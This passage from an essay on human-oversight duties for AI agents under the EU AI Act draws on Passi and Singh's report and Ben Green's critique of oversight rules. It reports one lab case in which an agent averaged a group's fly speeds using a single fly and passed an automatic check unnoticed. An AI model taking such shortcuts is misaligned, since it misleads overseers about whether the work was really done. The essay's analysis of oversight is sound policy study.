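Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether agent systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

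Many agents may never come under Article 14. In electricity supply, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component, which, according to the amending regulation, excludes systems intended solely for user assistance or efficiency. The provider's stated purpose determines whether a system is excluded. If the provider of agent 7 described it as a planning assistant, the agent might fall outside the rule even though the supervisor relies on it for a decision about cooling.

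### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published the most detailed criticism of making users responsible for overseeing AI agents. In that report, Passi and Singh argue that companies and policymakers treat the user as a safety mechanism but often withhold what a user would need to act as one. To oversee a system effectively, a user must understand it, see what it does, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly gave users a way to intervene, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

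Passi and Singh give the example of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take half an hour to read at an average speed. A person who approves such an answer without reading the log is formally in charge but has little idea how the agents reached it. They warn that this person may become a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for someone who is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

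Ben Green makes a stronger objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). If people cannot correct an algorithm's mistakes, a rule requiring oversight may do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. On this view, the legal requirement for a human overseer might lead an agency to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected.

There is still a good case for keeping the duty. Agents will go on making mistakes, and some are hard to catch without a person who understands the work. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the group, and the result happened to be close enough to pass the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Without a duty of oversight, an employer under pressure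 to save money could easily cut the time for such reviews.

The duty also gives builders a reason to provide records, controls and usable displays, because Article 14 places its design requirements on the provider. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Passi and Singh also want to keep human oversight, but they want builders and the organisations that deploy agents to share responsibility for it. They recommend that deployers set aside time for oversight and decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access or demand its records.

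Green would require organisations to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. The test shift could supply that evidence. If trained supervisors missed 30% of planted faults with twelve agents but 10% with four, the plant could assign fewer agents to each person, hire more supervisors or give the agents less important work. If it kept twelve agents per supervisor anyway, it would be hard to justify blaming the person on duty for the next missed fault.
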